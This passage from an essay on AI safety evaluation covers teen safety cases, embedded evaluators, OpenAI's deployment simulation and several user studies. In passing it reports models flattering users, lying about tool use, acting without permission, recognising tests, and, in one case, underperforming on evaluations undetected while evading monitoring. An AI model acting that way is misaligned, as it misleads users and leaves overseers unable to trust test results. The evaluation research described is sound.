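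Outside groups also look for harms that few others measure. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes Elevate, a benchmark from the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 attack on Muslim worshippers in New Zealand. The foundation tested 11 chatbots for the risk of radicalisation, starting with how they respond when a user brings them a grievance. Such a test can show whether a chatbot reinforces a user's grievance, but not whether a real person would then commit violence.

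CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reported that three in five AI models failed another outside test, by the group Tech Against Terrorism. A failure rate like this depends heavily on where the tester sets the pass mark. Campaigning groups choose their own tests, just as developers do, and an alarming result brings them attention. These groups are a useful check on developers because they have the opposite bias, but readers still need to see their methods.

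### A safety case for an assistant open to teenagers

Supporters of outside judgement usually want more from a developer than a list of scores. Many want a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The setting matters because evidence about adults typing in English may reveal little about children speaking Spanish.

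Stelling and colleagues write that safety cases for advanced AI typically argue that the model is unable to cause a particular harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it could, or that the model is unlikely to try. The developer of a chat assistant cannot argue that it is unable to give bad advice, and so has to rely mainly on safeguards.

Suppose a developer wants to release its assistant to everyone aged 13 and over in the United States, in English and text only. It claims that at least 95 percent of the time when a teenager discloses thoughts of self-harm, the assistant will refuse to help them harm themselves and will point them to someone who can help. The argument for this claim might have four steps.

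| Step | Evidence the developer could offer | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system applies its teen protections to teenagers **(weakest step)** | A trial of its age checks on users whose real ages it has verified | Teenagers who sign up as adults |
| 2. With the protections on, the assistant refuses to help with self-harm | Tests with direct requests, disguised requests and long conversations | Disguises that nobody has tried |
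| 3. It directs the teenager to help | Answers to prompts that psychiatrists have marked as needing a referral | Real teenagers may be less explicit |
| 4. If the assistant misses the danger, a parent is told in time | A trial of alerts on linked accounts | Families who never link accounts |

Step 1 is the weakest because the other three depend on it. Improving teen protections doesn't help a teenager who is using an adult account. Suppose the assistant responds properly 97 percent of the time in teen mode and 80 percent in adult mode. If one teenager in ten uses an adult account, the overall rate is 95.3 percent and the claim is barely true. If one in five does, the rate is 93.6 percent and the claim is false. The developer may have measured the rates for both modes carefully but have little idea what share of teenagers use adult accounts.

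The tests of ChatGPT suggest that the doubt is reasonable. Youth AI Safety Institute testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send about 1,000 prompts over seven days about subjects such as puberty, middle school and summer camp. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to teen mode, even after a tester gave their age as 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A week on a few invented accounts is a small test of a system that also uses longer patterns of activity, but a reviewer would be right to ask OpenAI for better evidence.

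Step 4 also worked badly. The testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parents' accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI later explained that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some test accounts had not been linked for that long. Others had, and the institute stood by its interpretation. In longer testing on other accounts, four alerts arrived, one three days after the first disclosure of a crisis.

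A developer could fix step 1 by giving everyone the teen protections until they prove they are adults. It would no longer have to guess anyone's age, but adults would have to show identification or accept a more restricted assistant. It could also narrow the claim to teenagers with verified accounts, but that would leave out those who lied about their age.

The four steps give a critic specific points to dispute, which a long table of test scores often doesn't. But the developer still writes the case, and a good writer can make a weak step look strong. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Apollo, a private evaluator, designed this approach for the risk that models will secretly work against their developers, but it would suit a claim about teenagers just as well.

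### What outside evaluators can do in 2026

The British and American governments' AI institutes have tested some models before launch since 2024, under voluntary agreements with the developers. The agreements gave the institutes no power to stop a launch. In their 2024 joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, the institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

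Private evaluators have often had to work in a hurry too. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently they often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that this is too late because a model can do damage inside the company long before release, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator itself. The first reason also matters less for everyday conversation, where the harm comes from the final version. Testers of a chat product mainly need that version early enough for their findings to change the launch, with the same prompts, filters and age checks that the public will get.

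Anthropic now allows much deeper access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, the company announced that a team from METR had started to receive access like an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others.

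Anthropic can still remove non-public information from what METR publishes. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent editing, but readers have to trust METR's reasoning where the redactions prevent them from following it.

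METR has no power to delay a launch. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. Adverse findings could still embarrass the company into waiting, particularly now that it has advertised the arrangement. At the end of September, the leading developers also signed an accord at the White House pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but that too is voluntary.

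Apollo warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. The current arrangements also focus on catastrophic risks. Child psychiatrists with the same access to ChatGPT for Teens before its launch would have been at least as useful to its users.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

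In November 2026, Amodei proposed that Congress make outside scrutiny compulsory. His outline covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to build more capable AI, and control over the pace of development at the frontier. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that he also suggested letting the government block training or releases. His reason was that only a law could bind every developer.

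Anthropic had published a more detailed framework in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would require covered developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. To stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers. This addresses a weakness in the voluntary arrangements, where the developer decides whom to invite.

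David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry has shaped for its own benefit. He argued that audits and embedded evaluators are fixed costs that a large laboratory with a single family of models can absorb, but that the plan "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models" that businesses are now building.

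Sacks is right about fixed costs. If an audit costs the same for everyone, a company with a thousandth of Anthropic's revenue pays a thousand times as large a share of its revenue. Anthropic would also find the rules easier to meet than most companies would, because it already employs evaluators. But a rule can be good even if it benefits the company that proposes it, so the charge of regulatory capture is a reason to examine who would have to comply. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for lighter requirements on smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. If Congress wrote that exemption into the law, most of the small custom models Sacks has in mind would avoid the cost.

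Another problem with the exemption is that small models can also be dangerous. As VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and alter until few safeguards remain. A companion app built on a model far from the frontier could also have a million teenage users. For conversational harm, the number and age of the users are a better guide to who needs outside review than the power of the model. A small company with a mass audience of children should pay for a review, but a university group with a password-protected demo shouldn't have to.

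Congress has not settled any of this. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a separate OpenAI proposal for giving far more detail on how it would override other laws than on its measurement methods, thresholds or assessors. A law written that way could remove existing protections before anyone had built their replacement.

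### Scarce, silent or dependent evaluators

Even a well-designed law would need people to carry it out. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Demand for audits is also rising, since California and dozens of countries want to make them mandatory, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). If every developer needed a team like METR's at once, many would get a poor one. An audit by someone who doesn't understand the system could be worse than none, because people would rely on it.

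The shortage is a good reason to start with the few largest developers. It is a weaker objection to outside tests of ordinary conversation, which depend less on rare knowledge of how models work than tests of whether a model is secretly undermining its developer. Many clinicians can judge whether an answer to a suicidal 14-year-old is adequate. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT through normal accounts, with advice from psychiatrists and other child-development specialists.

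Developers also have legitimate secrets. Anthropic explains that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. The first kind should stay private, as the Apertus team's test criteria did. The second deserves less protection from the people judging the product, yet Anthropic said it cut parts of METR's November report to avoid helping other AI developers. A regulator bound to secrecy could receive the full report while the public read the redacted one, so confidentiality doesn't require leaving the decision to the developer.

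Independence is harder to secure. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from the makers of some of the products it tests, though its harsh verdict on ChatGPT suggests that this funding has not softened its judgments.

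In a field this small, a rule against every friendship might exclude most of the people who are competent to do the work. The developer's control over the evaluator's access and future employment is a more serious problem, and easier to fix. A public body could choose the evaluator, pay it from a levy on developers and guarantee its access for a fixed period, so that it wouldn't lose the job over a critical report. Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators was the supervisors who work inside some banks, and they answer to a regulator that the bank can't dismiss.

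## Whether tests before release predict behaviour in use

Researchers, regulators and developers all rely on tests, and so must an evaluator whom the developer can't dismiss. Tests help with a release decision only if the results resemble how the model later behaves with real users. They didn't when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025.

### The update that users liked

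OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later. The update had been through the company's normal review, which had four main parts:

- automated tests of skills such as maths, coding and chat, and of the model's personality
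- "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt to use
- safety tests that could block a launch, mostly about harm by malicious users, with some questions on suicide and health
- an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with other users'

OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly raised sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its review included no test for sycophancy. It released the model on the strength of the good results, despite the testers' vague unease.

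A larger trial of the same kind would probably not have helped. OpenAI had trained the updated model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes weakened the training signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It then judged the model partly by the same ratings in the A/B test. Because the model had learned to win users' approval, that approval was poor evidence that nothing was wrong.

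OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. This quick repair supports the case for monitoring and rollback. But staff could see the problem within days because it was common, and a rare fault would have been much harder to notice.

The company promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence of them was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good.

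The clearest sign that OpenAI has kept this promise came 17 months later, when it held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

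Deception was on the 2025 list, so in this case OpenAI did what it had promised. The case is weaker evidence about flattery and emotional reliance, the faults that prompted the promise. OpenAI launched GPT-5 only three months after making that promise, while it was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress.

No one will find out whether the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra were right, because the public never used it. This skews the record of such tests, since a bad release can show that they were too lenient, but there is no way to see that they were too strict if the model is withheld.

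### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has since tried to forecast misbehaviour directly, with a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
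2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Settle the list of misbehaviours and the instructions for the graders, then count. If 8 answers in 100,000 encourage harmful dependency, the forecast is 8 per 100,000.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

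The usual alternative to deployment simulation is a set of hard prompts, collected from conversations in which earlier models went wrong. These can indicate which of two models handles difficult cases better, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates don't represent average use. Deployment simulation uses ordinary messages in their usual proportions, so its error rates should be close to those in actual use.

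The team tried this on about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats and people who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, so the results may not hold in those cases.

For disallowed content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92 percent), and the hard prompts correctly predicted 7 (54 percent). Across all the tracked categories, including those with no hard prompts, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 percent of such changes.

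The gap between 92 percent for deployment simulation and 54 percent for the hard prompts is less impressive once extremism is excluded. Extremism accounts for three of the hard prompts' six misses. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0 percent on those prompts, so the test predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, deployment simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. Deployment simulation is still ahead, and a test that no model fails is no use for detecting a change, but ten cases are not many.

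In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecasts of how often a behaviour would occur after release were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. If a behaviour actually occurs 10 times in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or just under 7. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish a common fault from a rare one, but cannot settle a close decision.

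### Where the forecasts failed

A developer could also skip the simulation and assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The team expected deployment simulation to predict GPT-5.4's behaviour more accurately than this assumption. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66, meaning that a result at least this favourable would occur about two-thirds of the time if neither method were better). The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 answers.

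| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools tripled, and deployment simulation predicted this almost exactly. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search, also tripled, but the simulation had predicted that it would nearly disappear.

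The error on emotional reliance is more worrying. This category covers answers that encourage harmful dependency or exclusivity, or that manipulate the user. The rate was forecast to fall slightly but rose by a factor of about 2.5. Anyone relying on this forecast to decide whether to block the launch would have seen no reason to do so.

Williams and colleagues defend the method by pointing out that it beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. But a developer can't know in advance which rates will change, and choosing only the categories where they did guarantees that the no-change assumption looks bad. Assuming no change was closer in six of the other nine categories.

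To find the causes of the errors, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that any difference from the real rates had to come from the replay and not from a change in what users were asking. The largest errors remained, probably in large part because the replay ran on different software from the live product. The team has since corrected this mismatch. It estimates that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect replay. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from the same release, and forecasts for later models would be a better test.

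Williams and colleagues registered their first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they improved the method and registered a new set on 20 April, the day before they looked at the results. They therefore couldn't have fitted the forecasts to the outcome, but a manager deciding on the release in March would have had only the first set. Those forecasts did no better than the no-change assumption, and their advantage over the hard prompts could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.13). Williams and colleagues disclose all this, as well as two mistakes whose correction made their method look worse.

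Even a perfect match between forecast and outcome would be limited evidence that the forecast was right, because the same graders produce both numbers. If they can't recognise a harm, they will count no cases of it in either the replay or real use, and the forecast will look correct. They also label only the last answer in each conversation, so they could miss a harm that builds up gradually.

OpenAI also doesn't expect deployment simulation to measure events that happen less than once in 200,000 messages, though a mass product could still produce many such failures. Old conversations lack the requests that people will make only once they discover what the new model can do. OpenAI therefore treats the method as an addition to red teaming, not a replacement.

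The automated search for unknown misbehaviour has had one success, and only in hindsight. It would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before release.

Sessions in which a model uses tools are harder to replay, because the model's next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. The team instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original session and the code as it stood at the time. When another model had to choose which of two coding sessions was real, it picked the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

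Outsiders, and groups releasing their first dialogue model, have no such conversations to replay. They can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Tests using WildChat also identified the better of two models 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. WildChat is therefore useful for finding out which faults are common, but gives weak support for choosing between two models. It may also work less well for another company's users, since its conversations came from ChatGPT and the team checked it only against ChatGPT.

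### Models that recognise a test

Replaying real conversations also helps reduce the problem of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in use.

Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For each kind of traditional test, it classed 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts as tests, compared with only 5.38 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people doing schoolwork or trying out the model.

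These figures show that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it thinks about being tested while answering. The team therefore searched the model's written reasoning. In two groups of tests for scheming and cheating, the model explicitly reasoned that someone was testing its alignment in 1.2 percent of cases in one group and 26.8 percent in the other, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. Automated monitors also flagged this awareness as affecting its decisions more often in those tests than in the replays. The awareness therefore probably distorted the test results to some extent, but the experiment did not measure how much it improved the scores.

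The 99 percent figure should also not be generalised to every safety test, because the tests in this comparison involved coding, maths, cheating and scheming, and none was a conversation with somebody in distress. OpenAI draws many of its other tests from real conversations, which should be harder for a model to recognise as tests. Realistic material can still make a model suspect a test. A reply beneath the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives the examples of a tool that returns an error and a file that has changed since the model last looked at it.

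Reading a model's reasoning may also become less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. If a model like this rarely mentions being in a test, that is weaker evidence that it doesn't recognise the test than it was for GPT-5.2.

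### What people do with the answers

All these methods examine the model's answers, but harm also depends on what users do with them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in Britain. Each person read about a medical problem, such as a sudden severe headache, and had to decide what kind of care to seek and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

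| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people using the models did no better than the control group at choosing care, and worse at naming conditions. This was partly because users didn't tell the models enough. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. Across the whole experiment, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations.

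The remaining failures occurred as information passed from the models back to people. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions that people finally listed, 39 percent were correct, so people were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

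Standard tests did little to predict these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on exam questions about a condition while people using it scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario. Simulated patients played by GPT-4o didn't predict the results well either. They named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people, and had difficulty with different scenarios. This suggests caution about the mental health tests in which a program plays the user, although those tests judge the model's replies, not the user's decisions.

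Because the researchers assigned people at random, the comparison with the control group is strong evidence about these three models. But the models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also imagining their illnesses. Someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or might be too frightened to think clearly.

### Emotional reliance over weeks

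Two randomised trials have studied emotional reliance. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month-long study lonelier, more dependent on it, and spending less time with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This is the best-known result, but it is only a correlation, since participants chose how long to talk. The questions the team registered in advance were about voice and topic, and those results were mixed. People given personal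 topics became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less dependent. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall.

A second trial gives developers more relevant evidence. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one open model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They adjusted the model's internal activity directly, which let them control its warmth more precisely than instructions would. About 2,000 British adults then each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

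In the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the advantage had fallen to 4 points. People's sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the friendly versions. Users were becoming more attached to the model even though they enjoyed it less. The month of conversations did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

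This finding helps explain why trials like the one for GPT-4o can mislead. A short trial measures a friendly model when its appeal is greatest and attachment has barely begun. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, they can attribute the difference in attachment to the model's manner. Fang and colleagues could not make the same causal claim about hours of use.

But the effects were modest. The friendly versions raised sadness at parting by about 6 points out of 100 on average, and much of the increase over time came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Brief daily sessions with volunteers may also have little in common with talking to a companion app all night.

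A developer could run the same kind of trial before launch. It would take about a month and could detect a small average change in attachment, but it could easily miss severe cases if they are rare.

### Distress spread over a conversation

Safeguards can also weaken within a single long conversation. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) note in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* that OpenAI has acknowledged this. Most tests still present a user's distress clearly and all at once, whereas people often mention their troubles in passing while asking for help with something else.

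Peart and colleagues worked with three mental health support workers to measure the difference. They wrote a conversation of 21 user messages about everyday tasks, such as cooking and replying to a friend, and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as the user sleeping badly and having no appetite. One version had all five signs in the last message, while the other had one sign in every fifth message. Two of the support workers decided how strongly a model should respond by the end, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside. The table shows how often six models met that standard.

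| Model | All signs in one message | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers expected almost the same response in both versions. Only one of them, in one of the nine scenarios, would have accepted a weaker response when the signs were spread out. Despite its 3 percent result, GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71 percent of those conversations, though it was usually less firm than the workers wanted. Grok 4.3 failed to acknowledge the distress at all in 57 percent.

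Both versions of the conversation were equally long, so the experiment isolates the effect of spreading the signs out but doesn't measure that of length. Peart and colleagues review earlier evidence on length from Kalinich and colleagues, who inserted suicidal statements at different points in real therapy transcripts. Models flagged the statements less reliably the later they came in the conversation.

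The grader was another Claude model, which might have been biased towards other Claude models. One of the researchers graded 80 replies by hand, and these grades closely matched the model's. Any such bias would distort the ranking of the models more than the drop measured within each model.

A more serious limit is that the team tested the models without system prompts, reasoning or the safeguards of the finished products. OpenAI has since reported gains for GPT-6 Astra in conversations where the danger isn't clear from any single message, and it has a safeguard that combines warning signs across conversations. ChatGPT today may therefore do much better than 3 percent. But the result weakens any claim about how a model handles distress spread across messages if that claim rests only on tests with clear, single messages.

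A scripted user can't respond to what the model says, so scripted tests miss harm that the two sides produce together. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes the risk as a dependence that forms gradually through empathy and comfort, without any single obvious violation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used simulated users who do respond, and found that risk built up over the conversation depending on what both the user and the chatbot said. Simulation lets researchers study dangerous exchanges that no ethics committee would allow with vulnerable people, but simulated users may behave unlike real ones, as the simulated patients did.

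Reading real conversations after release avoids that problem. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health support chatbot, and proposes using such audits alongside testing before release. The audit covered only suicide and self-injury on one specialised service. Audits of this kind can also find a failure only after a user has experienced it.

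## Whether a research release may meet a lower standard

Developers will always learn about some of a model's faults from its users. A research release lets them learn from a small group first. Many researchers think such a release shouldn't need the assurances expected of a product, but critics doubt that the group will stay small.

### The case for lighter duties

A research release has fewer users than a product, so it produces fewer failures, and those failures are less likely to harm the researchers using it. For example, someone studying how a chatbot answers suicidal users is in much less danger from a bad reply than a suicidal user is.

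Other scientists also need the model to check the work. Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold chatbots, for example, depended on an open model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, count such research among the benefits of open weights, along with independent checks for bias and for gaps between a developer's claims and its model's behaviour. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models. They acknowledge that the weights alone aren't enough to repeat the training, which also requires the data and code.

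Small budgets are another reason to allow a lower standard. A university group can't easily pay for outside red teaming or for staff to handle incidents, and if it kept its model private, nobody outside the group could look for faults.

Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, opposes regulating model weights. The Next Web quotes him calling them "raw research output, closer to science than product". He compares weights to steel and finished products to cars, and points out that governments crash-test only the cars. His company depends on people sharing models, but he is right that restricting weights would also stop a laboratory from adapting a model for rare diseases. The comparison works less well for dialogue models. Turning steel into a car takes a factory, whereas a Swiss web firm was using Apertus 1.5 to answer the public within a day of the model's release.

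Another argument is that a developer should count only the marginal risk, which is the harm a model adds beyond what people can already cause with existing models and other tools. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of succeeding with the best existing model and an 11 percent chance with the new one. The new model's marginal risk is one percentage point, and withholding it would still leave the attacker a 10 percent chance.

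The marginal-risk argument works better for deliberate misuse than for everyday harm. A criminal will look for the most useful model, so publishing a weaker one changes little. But a lonely teenager uses whichever chatbot a friend recommends, and may not have been looking for one at all. If that chatbot encourages them to hurt themselves, the possibility that another would have done the same does little to justify releasing it.

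### The case against

People who get a model released for research can use it for other purposes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have altered thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

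OpenAI can't roll back gpt-oss-120b, an open model it released in August 2025, the way it rolled back GPT-4o. Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month.

Research models are less likely than products to have filters and monitoring. A team that can't afford outside testing probably can't afford to pay people to watch conversations either, so a research demo can be less safe than a product running the same model.

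Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced groups to misuse the largest open models, because running and altering them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Smaller models don't have this protection.

### Partnership on AI's research category

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, has a separate list of practices for research releases. The developer considers whether the release showcases research artefacts such as a demo, whether commercial use would need significant further work, and whether the model is more limited than its commercial equivalents. A yes to any of these suggests that the release belongs in this category, which excludes small individual projects.

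The table compares recommended practices for general-purpose models such as chatbots. "Baseline" means a suggested minimum, and "extra" means a recommendation to go further.

| Practice | Research release | Open release | Hosted release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for new kinds of risk | Extra | Baseline | Baseline |
| Test the model internally | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Test whether further training could undo its safeguards | Baseline | Baseline | Not listed |
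| Get outside evaluation and red teaming | Not listed | Baseline | Baseline |
| Publish test methods, results and limits | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Give guidance to people building on the model | Extra | Baseline | Baseline |
| Forbid harmful uses in a licence or terms of use | Extra | Baseline | Baseline |
| Monitor the model after release | Baseline, as appropriate | Baseline, through user feedback | Baseline, continuously |
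| Set up incident reporting | Not listed | Baseline | Baseline |
| Set criteria for retiring the model | Not listed | Baseline | Baseline |

Dropping outside evaluation makes sense for a small team with a few expert users. Dropping incident reporting is harder to defend, because the team needs only an email address and someone to read the messages. The research list is the lightest for a released chatbot, but it still includes a test of whether further training could undo the safeguards, since other people may alter the model. The hosted list leaves this test out.

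The categories overlap, however. A university that posts weights for anyone to download meets the definition of open access, but it can also answer yes to the research questions and choose the shorter list. The Partnership tells developers who are unsure of a model's capability level to choose the higher one. A similar rule would work here: a developer whose release fits both categories would follow the list for the more public one.

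Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* has a separate checklist for open models, which relays a suggestion that developers test these models for abuse to a higher standard than closed ones, because developers can do less about abuse after an open release. The guidance also warns that a licence forbidding harmful uses is hard to enforce and may lead people to choose models with fewer conditions. For the most advanced models, it advises starting with restricted access and considering open release only later.

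### What happened to earlier releases

When Google withheld its chatbot Meena in January 2020, it exposed nobody outside the company and had nothing to withdraw. But about three months later, in April, Facebook published the weights of its first BlenderBot, which human raters preferred to Meena. The marginal-risk argument is most persuasive in a case like this, because Google's caution denied other researchers a model to study and soon protected hardly anyone. A developer well ahead of its competitors gains more time by waiting. Google may be in that position with Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, which it is withholding from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

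Meta opened a web demo of BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Within days the bot was repeating antisemitic claims and election conspiracy theories. Meta kept the demo open and reported that users had flagged 0.11 percent of 260,000 messages, or about 290, as inappropriate. Only a quarter of participants had given feedback, so the number of inappropriate messages was probably higher. The case for lighter duties still fits this demo well, because the visitors were adults who had been warned and Meta could have closed the page at any time.

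On 15 November 2022, Meta opened a public demo of Galactica, a model meant more for writing about science than for conversation. Visitors soon showed that it could produce authoritative-looking articles full of invented facts. Meta closed the demo after three days, which stopped casual use, but left the weights available to researchers.

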